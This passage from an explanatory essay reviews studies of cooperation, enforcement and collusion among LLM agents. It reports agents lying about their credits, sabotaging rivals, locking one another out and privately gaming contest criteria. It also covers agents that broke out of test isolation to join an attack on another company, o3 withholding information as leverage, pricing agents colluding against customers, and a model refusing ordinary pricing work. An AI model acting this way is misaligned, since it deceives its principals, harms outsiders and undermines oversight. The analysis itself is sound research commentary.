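| Choice of neighbours | agents cut their links to cheats | 1,352 |
| Regulator | fined and then suspended frequent cheats | 1,288 |
| None | agents had only messages and memory | 1,209 |
| Contracts | a side that broke signed terms paid 6 | 1,130 |
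| Reputation | everyone saw a score for each agent | 1,105 |
| Court | a complaint cost 1 and the guilty paid 5 | 852 |
| Sanctions | an agent paid 1 to take 3 from another | 685 |

The market did fairly well without any formal mechanism, probably because agents dealt with the same few neighbours and remembered who had cheated them. The mediator improved on this by making cheating impossible in the 58 per cent of trades that went through it.

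Contracts took several steps to propose, review and sign. Agents drew up 4,817 of them, rejected or ignored 1,448, and broke about a fifth of those that came due. They completed only 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 in the market with no mechanism. In Tewolde and colleagues' experiment, a single vote settled the contract for the whole game, so the effort of signing may explain more of the difference than any weakness in contracts themselves.

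Ng and Shen then wrote prompts for agents trying to wreck the market that had the mediator. The most effective attack lowered honest agents' utility by 13 per cent. The attackers cited real trades and added claims about other traders' motives that nobody could check, so honest agents traded less with one another. The mediator could guarantee a trade only after two agents had decided to make it. Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, and an early version of the attack raised utility by 14 per cent. Differences of that size could be chance, but the gap between the mediator and sanctions is much larger.

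Agreements can also help when the main obstacle is fear rather than greed. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) simulated a bank with fifteen depositors that would survive if enough of them left their money in. Across seven models, the bank failed in 77 per cent of trials with no mechanism, and in 26 per cent when depositors could form coalitions whose members had to give notice before withdrawing. Across the study's three financial settings, paying agents to commit won less early support than unpaid agreements. This makes sense in a situation like a stag hunt, where people mainly need to know that others will stay. But the best mechanism varied. When a borrower needed lenders to renew their loans, agreements that the borrower requested worked better than coalitions.

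### Leaving punishment to others

Ng and Shen blame the poor result of sanctions on the second-order free-rider problem, in which each agent left it to others to spend utility punishing cheats. This cannot be the whole explanation, because if nobody had used the sanctions, the market with sanctions should have done about as well as the one with no mechanism. Instead it earned 43 per cent less, and it was already far behind in the first 50 rounds, before the cheating programs arrived. Perhaps agents wasted utility punishing one another, or the threat of punishment discouraged them from trading.

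*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied enforcement more directly by adapting the experiment of Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, choosing in each round between a group with sanctions and one without. The prompt contained no instruction to be selfish or to cooperate.

Some *reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, often avoided the sanctioning group and free-rode on others' contributions. OpenAI's o1-mini chose the sanctioning group only 28 per cent of the time and contributed at most 5 of its 20 tokens in 69 per cent of its decisions. o1-preview chose the group 48 per cent of the time and contributed that little in 51 per cent of its decisions. Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which are not reasoning models, chose the group at least 97 per cent of the time and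 never contributed so little. But o3-mini, a reasoning model, always chose the group at its medium setting and never free-rode. The tests date from early 2025, and o1-preview had only one run. In Tewolde and colleagues' later experiment, models without reasoning also defected when told to maximise their own points.

Even the cooperative models rarely punished anyone. In the original experiment, people punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the reverse. Rewards only move tokens between members, so they don't reduce the group's total, but a free rider loses little by not receiving them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also found that models which contributed more over time usually gave cooperative reasons for doing so. Their high contributions may therefore come more from the dispositions they brought to the group than from its power to punish.

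### Blocking crimes and punishing them

In *Guardrails Between Agents*, a simulation study from November 2026, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin compared punishing harmful acts with blocking them. They rebuilt a virtual town from an earlier study in which all ten agents running on the model Grok had died within four days. They used a newer Grok model and gave the agents 39 possible actions, including four crimes: punching, intimidating, stealing and arson. In some runs, a rule blocked every crime before it took effect. In others, victims and witnesses could report a crime, and the offender received a penalty if the report was proven.

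In eight runs with the blocking rule, no crimes took place and the software refused 124 attempts. The absence of crimes was nearly guaranteed by definition, because only four commands counted as crimes and the rule blocked all four. Blocking did not reform any agent, and one agent, Anchor, made 109 of the attempts. Covering every harmful action also matters. When a looser version of the rule allowed a limited number of each crime, agents in one run used up their allowance of intimidation and turned to punching.

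Sanctions did worse. In the first comparison, which ran each condition five times, agents committed 191 crimes with no enforcement and 267 and 260 under two versions of enforcement. But victims had to walk to a police station to report a crime, and few did. The researchers then let agents report from anywhere, and compared proof by witnesses with proof from a signed record of every action.

| Five runs each, reports from anywhere | Proof by witnesses | Proof from the record |
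|---|---|---|
| Share of reports proven | 42% | 92% |
| Crimes by Anchor | 126 | 107 |
| Crimes by the other nine agents | 28 | 11 |

Crime was lower when proof was more certain, especially among the nine agents other than Anchor. The agents' instructions may explain this instead, because they also said that reported crimes would always be proven. Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept committing crimes. After a sanction, the typical offender committed another crime within one hour of simulated time. Offenders also attacked the agents who had reported them, so reporting exposed agents to retaliation, as punishing did for some people in laboratory experiments.

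These results are narrow. They come from one model, with three to five short runs per condition, and nearly all the sanctions were against one character, whose profile included an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict". The agents could not attack the software that enforced the rules. All three researchers had helped design the technology they were testing, although they registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run.

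### When a penalty can deter an agent

Anchor's behaviour has two possible explanations. One is that the penalties were too small. Hyland-Wood and colleagues calculate that an act of intimidation gained the offender 80 points of influence, which raised its pay, and that the offender lost 210 points if a report was proven. Since victims and witnesses reported only about a third of crimes, the expected penalty was 69 points with the signed record and 34 with witnesses. Both are less than the 80 points gained, so a purely selfish agent would have had reason to offend. The earlier condition on *qF* requires a fine of about 240 points with the record and 500 with witnesses.

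The other explanation is that Anchor did not care about the points. In its written reasoning, it treated a report as more conflict, which was what it was meant to seek under its profile. In the earlier runs, switching off the effects of influence had not clearly reduced crime, so the agents probably weren't offending for the gain. If so, a fine of 500 points might have failed too, but nobody tried one.

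Deterrence works only on an agent that wants what the penalty takes away, expects to be caught and can change its behaviour in response. Hobbes could assume this about people, since nearly everyone fears death and prison. A language-model agent gets its goals from its training and its prompt, and a sanction usually changes neither. If its memory is wiped between tasks, it may not know it was punished. Hyland-Wood and colleagues suggest that deterring such an agent may depend more on what someone has told it to want than on what happens to it.

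Agreements also depend on what the agents want. A contract that awards points appeals to an agent that wants points, and Tewolde and colleagues' instructions ensured that their agents did. Anchor might never have signed such a contract. But agents that want what an agreement offers can use it to protect themselves from one another. In Ng and Shen's market, neither side could cheat once both had handed a trade to the mediator.

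Blocking an act does not depend on the agent's motives, but someone must be able to specify in advance which acts are harmful, and software that can block a punch cannot recognise a misleading remark. The operator must also be honest. In their final study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the agents among three organisations and let one of them run the system. There were no crimes when that organisation was honest. When the researchers programmed it to cheat, it allowed 71 crimes by Anchor, one of its own agents, upheld none of 42 complaints and convicted innocent agents on all 55 of its false reports. The victims kept complaining, and nobody proposed expelling any of the cheating organisation's agents.

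The same cheating achieved nothing when every organisation kept a copy of the record and an action needed every other organisation's approval. A single honest organisation could then stop a crime, and it had a selfish reason to do so, because its own agents might be the next victims.

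## How much a model's dispositions matter in a group

Every mechanism tested on language models was in place before the agents met. Outside such tests, one company's buying agent may deal with another's selling agent with no court, shared record or mediator set up for them. Hyland-Wood and colleagues point out that in many real tasks no single party controls all the agents or is trusted by all of them. Without such mechanisms, how the agents treat one another depends largely on how their developers trained them.

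### The case for training good character

Anthropic argues for trained character in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which it also uses to train its Claude models. The document compares giving a model clear rules with cultivating good values and judgment in it. Rules are predictable, make violations easier to spot, and don't require trust in the model's good sense. But nobody can write a rule for every situation, and a model that rigidly follows a rule in a case nobody foresaw may defeat the rule's purpose.

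They also argue that a model may learn something broader from a rule than the rule itself. If a developer trains a model to recommend professional help whenever someone raises an emotional topic, even when this won't help the person, the model may learn that it is the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself from blame than about the person it is talking to. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes had a similar concern about the lasting effects of incentives on people.

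Askell and Carlsmith still want firm rules where mistakes would cause severe harm, where a model's judgment may not be robust, or where flexibility would invite manipulation. For example, if a model could be talked into helping with a biological weapon, people would have a reason to keep trying. They also rank human oversight above the model's own ethics, because they worry that their attempt to give it good values may fail.

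Anthropic's case for honesty is partly about incentives. Claude talks to so many people that it is in "an unusually repeated game", in which a lie that seems justified in one conversation can damage trust in all the others. But Anthropic is the one that loses customers, and Claude loses nothing it would notice unless training has taught it to care. Training turns Anthropic's incentive to protect trust into a disposition in Claude to be honest.

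The January edition of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) also covers other companies' agents. Claude should be courteous to those that are courteous too and may treat adversarial ones with suspicion, much as a conditional cooperator would. When it negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests.

One developer's training does not bind another developer's agents. The document doesn't cover all of Anthropic's own models, since its preface limits it to those on general release. An honest selling agent may face a buying agent whose developer cared only about winning. If the seller can't tell whether the buyer is honest, it has to be as wary as the righteous in Hobbes's argument.

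### The same town with different models

If dispositions matter, changing the model should change the outcome even when the situation stays the same. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Emergence World*, using the virtual town that Hyland-Wood and colleagues later rebuilt. They ran five copies of the town for 15 simulated days, each starting with ten agents and the same roles, resources and rules. The agents had to keep up their energy to stay alive. The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the software didn't block or punish these acts. The agents could impose sanctions themselves if 70 per cent of those voting agreed.

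| Model behind the agents | Survivors out of ten | Violence | Deceptions confirmed from records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | none | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | extreme | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | extreme | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | low | 0 |
| A mixture of all four | 3 | medium | 12 |

Peaceful dispositions were not enough to keep the GPT-5-mini agents' town going. The agents rarely harmed one another, but they never voted or learned to coordinate, and they all died, presumably from lack of energy.

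The Claude agents committed no theft, violence or arson and added 32 articles to the town's constitution. They voted in favour 98 per cent of the time, which suggests rubber-stamping on Akkil and colleagues' scale. They were also caught in the most lies. Typically, an agent with unspent credits on the ledger told its neighbours that it had none left and would shut down unless they sent some. The Claude agents had more time to lie than the Grok agents, whose town was short-lived, but the Gemini town lasted as long as the Claude town and had fewer than a third as many confirmed deceptions.

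Agents also behaved differently when they lived with agents running on other models. Grok agents broke the rules against theft, violence and arson in 4.6 per cent of their actions when they lived only with other Grok agents, but in 0.4 per cent in the mixed town. Claude agents committed no violations when they lived only with each other, while the two in the mixed town committed three between them. Akkil and colleagues think agents pick up the norms of those around them. However, the mixed town had only three Grok agents, and agents running on the same model could differ greatly. Two of the three Gemini agents there committed 91 per cent of the town's violations, while the third committed three.

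Akkil and colleagues report one run of each town, using the developers' cheaper models, and say that other runs ended in broadly the same way. This is too little evidence to rank the models, but the towns differed so much that the choice of model clearly mattered.

### Three agents with incompatible tasks

Good behaviour in the town did not carry over to a sharper conflict. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of a model each had instructions to translate the same program into a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. At most one user could get the version they had asked for, and the program might not work for anyone while the agents fought.

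Copies of every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, disguised their own and locked each other out. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of the runs ended in a truce, in which all three agents agreed to stand down or settle the matter some other way. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. Sonnet 4.6 had kept the virtual town free of violence for 15 days, but the town's rules explicitly forbade violence, and its agents did not start with tasks that made them rivals.

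In many successful truces, agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions. They apologised, removed what they had planted and asked a human to decide. But the figure of 98 per cent makes Mythos 5 look gentler than it was, because in some of those runs one agent had won by locking the others out and only later restored their access. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating, and that they can use force faster.

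In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest in which they would measure each version's performance and keep the best. The agent working in Rust, a language known for its speed, looked for criteria that would seem neutral but would probably let it win. In its private reasoning, it warned itself not to be "seen as metric shopping". It won, and the other two gave up their claims to the program.

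Nothing forced the losers to accept the result, so they seem to have kept a promise to their own disadvantage. But much of the loss fell on their users, who had not made the promise. Rose gives up her own $2 when she declines to cheat Bill, whereas an agent that concedes a contest gives up what its user asked for, and these users had not agreed to the contest or its criteria. An employee who settled a dispute between clients this way without asking them might well be in trouble. Asking a human was the better solution, though it works only when somebody is available to answer.

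### Do more capable models cooperate more?

Early experiments suggested that a model's dispositions might matter in a group. In 2024, Giorgio Piatti and colleagues built GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a resource, such as a lake full of fish, that collapses if they take too much. Only the most powerful models of the time preserved it, and even the best did so in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Agents did better when their prompts led them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did, the question that Binmore rejected.

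Newer evidence is less favourable to the idea. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, removed the dilemma. Ten copies of a model had tasks that required information held by other copies. Sending information carried no penalty and the sender kept it too, so even a selfish agent had no reason to refuse. All ten also had instructions to cooperate and to maximise the group's total revenue.

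A simple program completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds by asking for everything it needed and sending everything it was asked for. OpenAI's o3 completed 17 per cent as many, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the eight models, with 79 per cent. Performance had almost no correlation with general capability across the models, although eight are too few to rule out a moderate link.

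Yadav and colleagues then automated half of the exchange to separate unwillingness from incompetence.

| Share of the maximum reached | Model does everything | Software makes the requests | Software answers the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

o3 could clearly do the tasks, since it did nearly as well as possible when software answered every request, but it did badly when it had to answer the requests itself. In about 39 per cent of its private reasoning, o3 explicitly talked about withholding information or using it as leverage, and one copy called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Neither Gemini 2.5 Pro nor Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned this way. The comparison between o3 and o3-mini is less striking than it first appears, because o3-mini did almost as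 badly as o3 once software made the requests.

A small incentive made up for much of o3's unwillingness to share. When senders received a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece they shared, o3's output nearly tripled, to about half the maximum. Claude Sonnet 4, which had already been sharing freely, completed about 5 per cent fewer tasks with the bonus. That drop is within the margin of error, so there is no clear sign that the bonus made it less willing to help.

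Another of Anthropic's experiments shows that thinking alike can do little to help agents. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, copies of a model that could talk to one another settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time. This sharply reduced their rewards, though Anthropic gives no figures. Being alike helps only agents that take it into account when they choose; otherwise, copies make the same mistake together. In a related test, agents that shared a job queue flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

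Capability does seem to help when agents have to reason about what others know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as which person to hire. The facts they all had favoured the worse option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the better one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups of other models. But the agents all wanted the same outcome, so the test doesn't show whether the more capable model would share a fact that hurt its own side.

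### Agents that gave up their own task

Some agents have taken risks for a group without being told to. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart during a test found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on another company, Hugging Face. The evaluation organisation METR studied their messages and private reasoning, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempt at the task but gave the others useful information. A number of them crashed or ended their own runs this way.

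Many of these agents had little left to lose, although their behavior resembles cooperation at a net loss. Recruiting agents looked for others that had nearly used up their budget, and sometimes pressured them heavily. Some volunteers already believed that their own attempt had failed, so helping the group required about as little sacrifice as sharing information did in Yadav and colleagues' experiment.

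The sociologist Or Rubin, in i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), suggests three explanations. Training may have made the models so agreeable that they give in to repeated requests, they may have absorbed examples of solidarity from human writing, or developers may have rewarded groups of agents for shared success. The recruiters' pressure fits the first explanation best, but nobody has tested the three against one another. If the first is right, an agent's agreeableness would also make it easy to exploit.

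### Would good dispositions last?

In most of these experiments, models received no later reward or penalty for their behavior, and the longest experiment lasted 15 simulated days. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about selection, which premise 3 of the argument for structure relies on.

In a 2024 experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, copies of one model took turns donating to one another, and each recipient received twice what the donor gave up. Donors could see how a recipient had treated others. After each generation, the half of the agents that had earned the most survived, and newcomers saw the survivors' strategies before choosing their own. Cooperation grew among copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet but much less among copies of Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o, so the effect of selection depended on the model. Letting agents give up resources to punish one another raised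 earnings only among the Claude agents. But each population contained a single model, so a cheating model from another developer could not displace a cooperative one. In Tewolde and colleagues' simulation without a cooperation mechanism, other models displaced GPT-4o.

Users may do the selecting, and many will want an agent that wins. Suppose two agents have incompatible tasks, and success is worth $4 to the user who gets it. If both agents are willing to hold a fair contest, each user expects $2. A forceful agent takes the whole $4 from a peaceful one, but when two forceful agents meet, neither succeeds and each user loses $1. If a share *f* of agents are forceful, the average payoffs are

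peaceful: 2(1 − *f*)

forceful: 4(1 − *f*) − *f*.

The two types earn the same when *f* is 2/3. If users keep switching to whichever type earns more, two thirds of agents end up forceful and users average about $0.67, a third of what they would get if every agent were peaceful. The remaining third of agents stay peaceful because they avoid costly fights.

Models with good dispositions would do better if agents could verify which model they were dealing with. A developer's name could then serve as a sign of character, as blushing does in Frank's theory, though an imperfect one, since a user can tell an honest model to pursue only the user's gain. Protecting peaceful agents directly may be easier. If the server in Anthropic's experiment had prevented agents from locking one another out, a forceful agent would have lost much of its advantage.

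## Cooperation that harms outsiders

When Anthropic's agents settled their dispute with a contest, the losing agents' users were left worse off. Cooperation also harms outsiders in Tucker's original story of the prisoner's dilemma, where two robbers cooperate by keeping silent and their victims would much rather they confessed. *Collusion* is cooperation within a group at the expense of people outside it, and the theory that explains sustained cooperation also explains why collusion lasts.

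### Two bakers

Suppose Rose and Bill are the only bakers in a town. Their bread is equally good, and a loaf costs $2 to make. Each day 60 customers would pay up to $5 for a loaf, and another 40 would pay up to $3. If the bakers compete, they undercut each other until bread sells for $2 and neither makes a profit. If both charge $5, they sell 60 loaves between them and each makes a $90 profit.

By charging a cent less than Bill, Rose could sell all 60 loaves and make almost $180 that day. But if Bill then sells at cost for ever, she makes nothing afterwards. Keeping the high price is at least as good for her when

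90/(1 − δ) ≥ 180, or δ ≥ 1/2.

This is the grim trigger condition with T = 180, R = 90 and P = 0. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, extend it to *n* equal sellers. Each gets only 1/*n* of the profit from the high price but could still take all of it for a day, so the threshold becomes

δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

The minimum discount factor δ needed to sustain collusion is 2/3 for three sellers and 3/4 for four. At δ = 0.6, two bakers could keep the price at $5, but three would have to sell at cost.

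Sellers who can change their prices every day are usually patient enough to sustain collusion. At a yearly interest rate of 5 per cent, a dollar tomorrow is worth almost as much as a dollar today, so this would hold even for a cartel of thousands. Ivaldi and colleagues point to other obstacles, such as newcomers who undercut the cartel and the difficulty of settling on a price without discussing it. Firms can still engage in *tacit collusion*, or collusion without discussion, if each expects the others to punish a price cut.

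The customers are not players, so they affect whether the high price is an equilibrium only through the number of loaves they buy, not through their losses. When bread costs $2, the customers together get $220 more in value than they pay. When it costs $5, they get no net value, because 60 of them pay all that the bread is worth to them and the other 40 go without. The high price is a Pareto improvement if only Rose and Bill are counted, since the bakers gain $180 a day, but the town as a whole loses $40 a day.

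Much of what helps honest traders cooperate also helps a cartel. Ivaldi and colleagues list frequent dealings, prices everyone can see and barriers to newcomers among the conditions that make collusion easier. Good character can also help sustain a cartel. If Rose dislikes cheating Bill as much as she dislikes losing $30, she will keep the high price at any δ above 0.4. Even general kindness may not protect the customers. Suppose Rose values a dollar to anyone else, baker or customer, as much as α dollars to herself. Compared with selling at cost, the high price is worth 90 + 90α − 220α to her, so she prefers it unless α is above about 0.69.

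### Programs that keep prices high

Sellers increasingly let software set their prices, and this software can collude without anyone intending it to. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The program keeps a table of the estimated profit from each possible price, given what happened in the last round. It picks prices at random at first and relies more on the table as it learns. On a scale where 0 is the profit under competition and 1 is the profit of a monopoly, pairs of these programs reached between 0.7 and 0.9.

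High prices alone don't prove collusion, since the programs might have failed to discover that undercutting pays. The researchers therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program then cut its price too, and prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. In more than 95 per cent of cases, this punishment made the original cut unprofitable. The programs never learned grim trigger, which would have trapped them in a price war the first time one of them experimented with a lower price.

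The programs also responded to the structure of the game much as the theory predicts. When the researchers lowered δ from 0.95 to 0.35, the score fell from above 0.8 to 0.16. The score was 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. A table of expected profits has no goodwill or malice, so this is unusually clean evidence that structure can sustain cooperation without good character. But the programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds before their behavior stabilized, which made it doubtful that they would cooperate in a real market.

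Language models don't need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices in a similar market for 300 rounds. The instructions were to maximise the user's long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or of the rival being a program. Prices still rose above the competitive level.

Small changes in the wording of the instructions had a large effect on prices and profits. Some copies had instructions that repeated the importance of profit, while others had a reminder that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. Copies without the reminder charged more and earned nearly as much as a monopoly would. They confirmed that undercutting sells more every time the researchers asked, but they used this fact in their plans less often than the other copies did.

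The copies kept notes between rounds, and in some they wrote that they wanted to avoid a price war. To test whether such thoughts affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the game and replaced the notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. Prices rose by about 5 per cent of a monopolist's markup, and fell by about the same amount when the replacement was about undercutting instead.

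The evidence that the models were weighing future profits against present ones is weaker. In another version, the researchers told the models that profit is always better sooner than later. A low enough δ should make collusion collapse, but the average price barely moved, and the models' notes mentioned price wars more often. The instruction may have been too vague to lower δ much, or it may have drawn the models' attention to the future profits it was meant to make them discount. Either way, the Q-learning programs fit the theory of repeated games better than GPT-4 does.

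GPT-5.2 shows the same tendency as GPT-4. In February 2026, two copies of it charged 1.79 on average in a market where the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.92.

The sellers in these experiments need not have wanted this outcome. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered that it wouldn't. A merchant who believed that answer could still end up overcharging customers. Competition law may not protect those customers, because it typically targets explicit agreements, as Calvano and colleagues point out.

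Agents that can talk to each other also make explicit agreements. In a pricing game from August 2026, Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell goods with the same wholesale price, each for its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one warned in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and they had agreed on minimum prices by the third.

When Anthropic removed the channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny on a public listings board. Anthropic also counts this as collusion, but sellers with equal costs who compete hard charge the same price too. Without knowing how far these prices were above wholesale, we cannot tell collusion from competition. The agreed price floors are much better evidence of collusion.

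### A prohibition and a penalty

Pierucci and colleagues tested whether their system of published rules and automatic penalties could stop language models from colluding. In their market, two firms make the same two products and choose quantities rather than prices (*Cournot competition*). Each product sells for 100 − *Q*/2 dollars, where *Q* is the total quantity on sale. One firm can make the first product for $40 a unit and the second for $50, and the other firm's costs are reversed.

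If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of the product that costs it less to make and 27 of the other, and both products sell for about $63. If they divide the market instead, each makes only its lower-cost product, producing 60 units and charging $70. Each firm's profit rises from about $1,444 to $1,800 a round, and the buyers of each product together lose about $444.

The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three pairs of the same model and three mixed pairs. Pierucci and colleagues ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions. One condition had no rule against collusion. In another, every firm's prompt forbade coordinating output, dividing the market and holding back production to raise prices.

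Under the remaining condition, a monitoring program checked for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a product. Offenders received a warning, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, and finally a suspension. Every round, each firm saw its own status, the other firm's status and advice on how to regain good standing.

The researchers scored each run from 0 to 4 on how much more the firms specialised, and how much more a single firm dominated each product, than under competition.

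| 90 runs per condition | No rule | Written prohibition | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Enforcement lowered the average score in all six pairings. The prohibition had no reliable effect. Under it, the score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 with two copies of Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with two copies of GPT-5 Mini.

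The threat alone was rarely enough. The system took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. The firms also received more specific guidance than those with the prohibition, including regular advice to spread their production across both products. Testing the advice without fines would show how much of the improvement came from the penalties.

More seriously, the score measures how firms divide a market, not what buyers pay. In the earlier experiment that Pierucci and colleagues took as their model, each firm often settled on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. That division would count as severe collusion, yet with 85 units of each product on sale, the price would be $57.50, lower than under competition. The monitoring program in the later experiment also penalised the same patterns that the score measures. The later experiment is therefore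 good evidence that enforced rules can change the behaviour they target, but much weaker evidence that they protected buyers. The firms' profits were 16 per cent lower than with no rule, but the fines may account for part of that.

### Is a prompt a test of virtue?

The failure of the written prohibition may not be a failure of good character, because virtue is a standing motive and the prohibition was an instruction that competed with another instruction. The same prompt made long-run profit the firm's objective, and the prohibition itself encouraged each firm to choose the quantities that would maximise its own profit. Similarly, if an employee with a demanding sales target ignores a notice about fair competition on the office wall, that may reflect the employer's priorities more than the employee's conscience.

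Pierucci and colleagues call this condition "Constitutional", but they distinguish it from Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training models on written principles. Adding a paragraph to a prompt doesn't change the model's training. To test virtue, researchers would need to put models with different training in the same market, with no prohibition, and compare the prices buyers paid.

One small result suggests that trained dispositions can affect pricing, though not always usefully. Before their main experiment, Fish and colleagues had several models set prices for a seller with no competitor, so collusion was impossible. An older Claude model still refused to continue in two of three runs, and in one refusal it wrote that its advice might "take advantage of consumers". A merchant who gets such a refusal will probably switch to a model that complies, so the customers gain nothing.

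Pierucci and colleagues also propose using warnings and fines as training feedback, so that models learn to comply. This resembles Aristotle's view of legislation. But a model trained this way might learn only to stay below the monitor's thresholds, which the researchers recognise as a danger of fixed thresholds in general.

### Whose interests count

Cooperation is stable when no player would gain by abandoning it. Whether it is good depends on how it affects everyone, including people who aren't players. The folk theorem applies to a bakers' cartel as well as to honest trade, so proving that an arrangement will last doesn't give us a reason to want it to last.

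Sometimes, then, incentives have to be designed to break up cooperation, as the prosecutor tried to do with the two robbers. Suppose a competition authority pays $180 to any baker who undercuts the cartel and reports it. Rose can then make $360 on the day she defects, and the threshold for keeping the high price rises from 1/2 to 3/4. Secret discounts would also help the customers, because Bill can't punish a price cut he doesn't see.

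The authority first has to decide which cooperation to break. Pierucci and colleagues mention the *boundary problem*, the difficulty of telling harmful collusion from beneficial cooperation. The fishing communities that Ostrom admired may agree to catch less, watch one another, punish cheats and keep outsiders away, and a quantity cartel does the same. Both may raise the price of fish for this year's buyers, but the fishers' agreement may also ensure that there are fish to buy in ten years. A monitor that looked only for joint cuts in output could not tell the two apart.

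Incentives can enforce a rule that forbids or allows such cooperation, but they cannot show which rule is right, and even a complete list of gains and losses may not settle the question. The bakers' cartel costs the customers $40 a day more than it earns the bakers, which is a good reason to forbid it if a dollar matters equally whoever has it. Someone might judge differently if the bakers were destitute and their customers rich. Many countries forbid shops to agree on prices but allow workers to bargain together over wages, which are also a price. Defenders of that exception usually appeal to fairness or to the weak position of a worker who bargains alone.

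Incentives can also distort the town's decision about whether to break up the cartel. Each baker stands to lose $90 a day if it does, while no customer would gain more than $3. The bakers therefore have good reason to lobby the town council, while each customer has good reason to leave the lobbying to others. A selfish councillor will probably side with the bakers unless the customers can vote the councillor out. Fines can make selfish bakers obey a rule that protects customers, but the town will adopt such a rule only if the people who write it care about the customers or answer to them.
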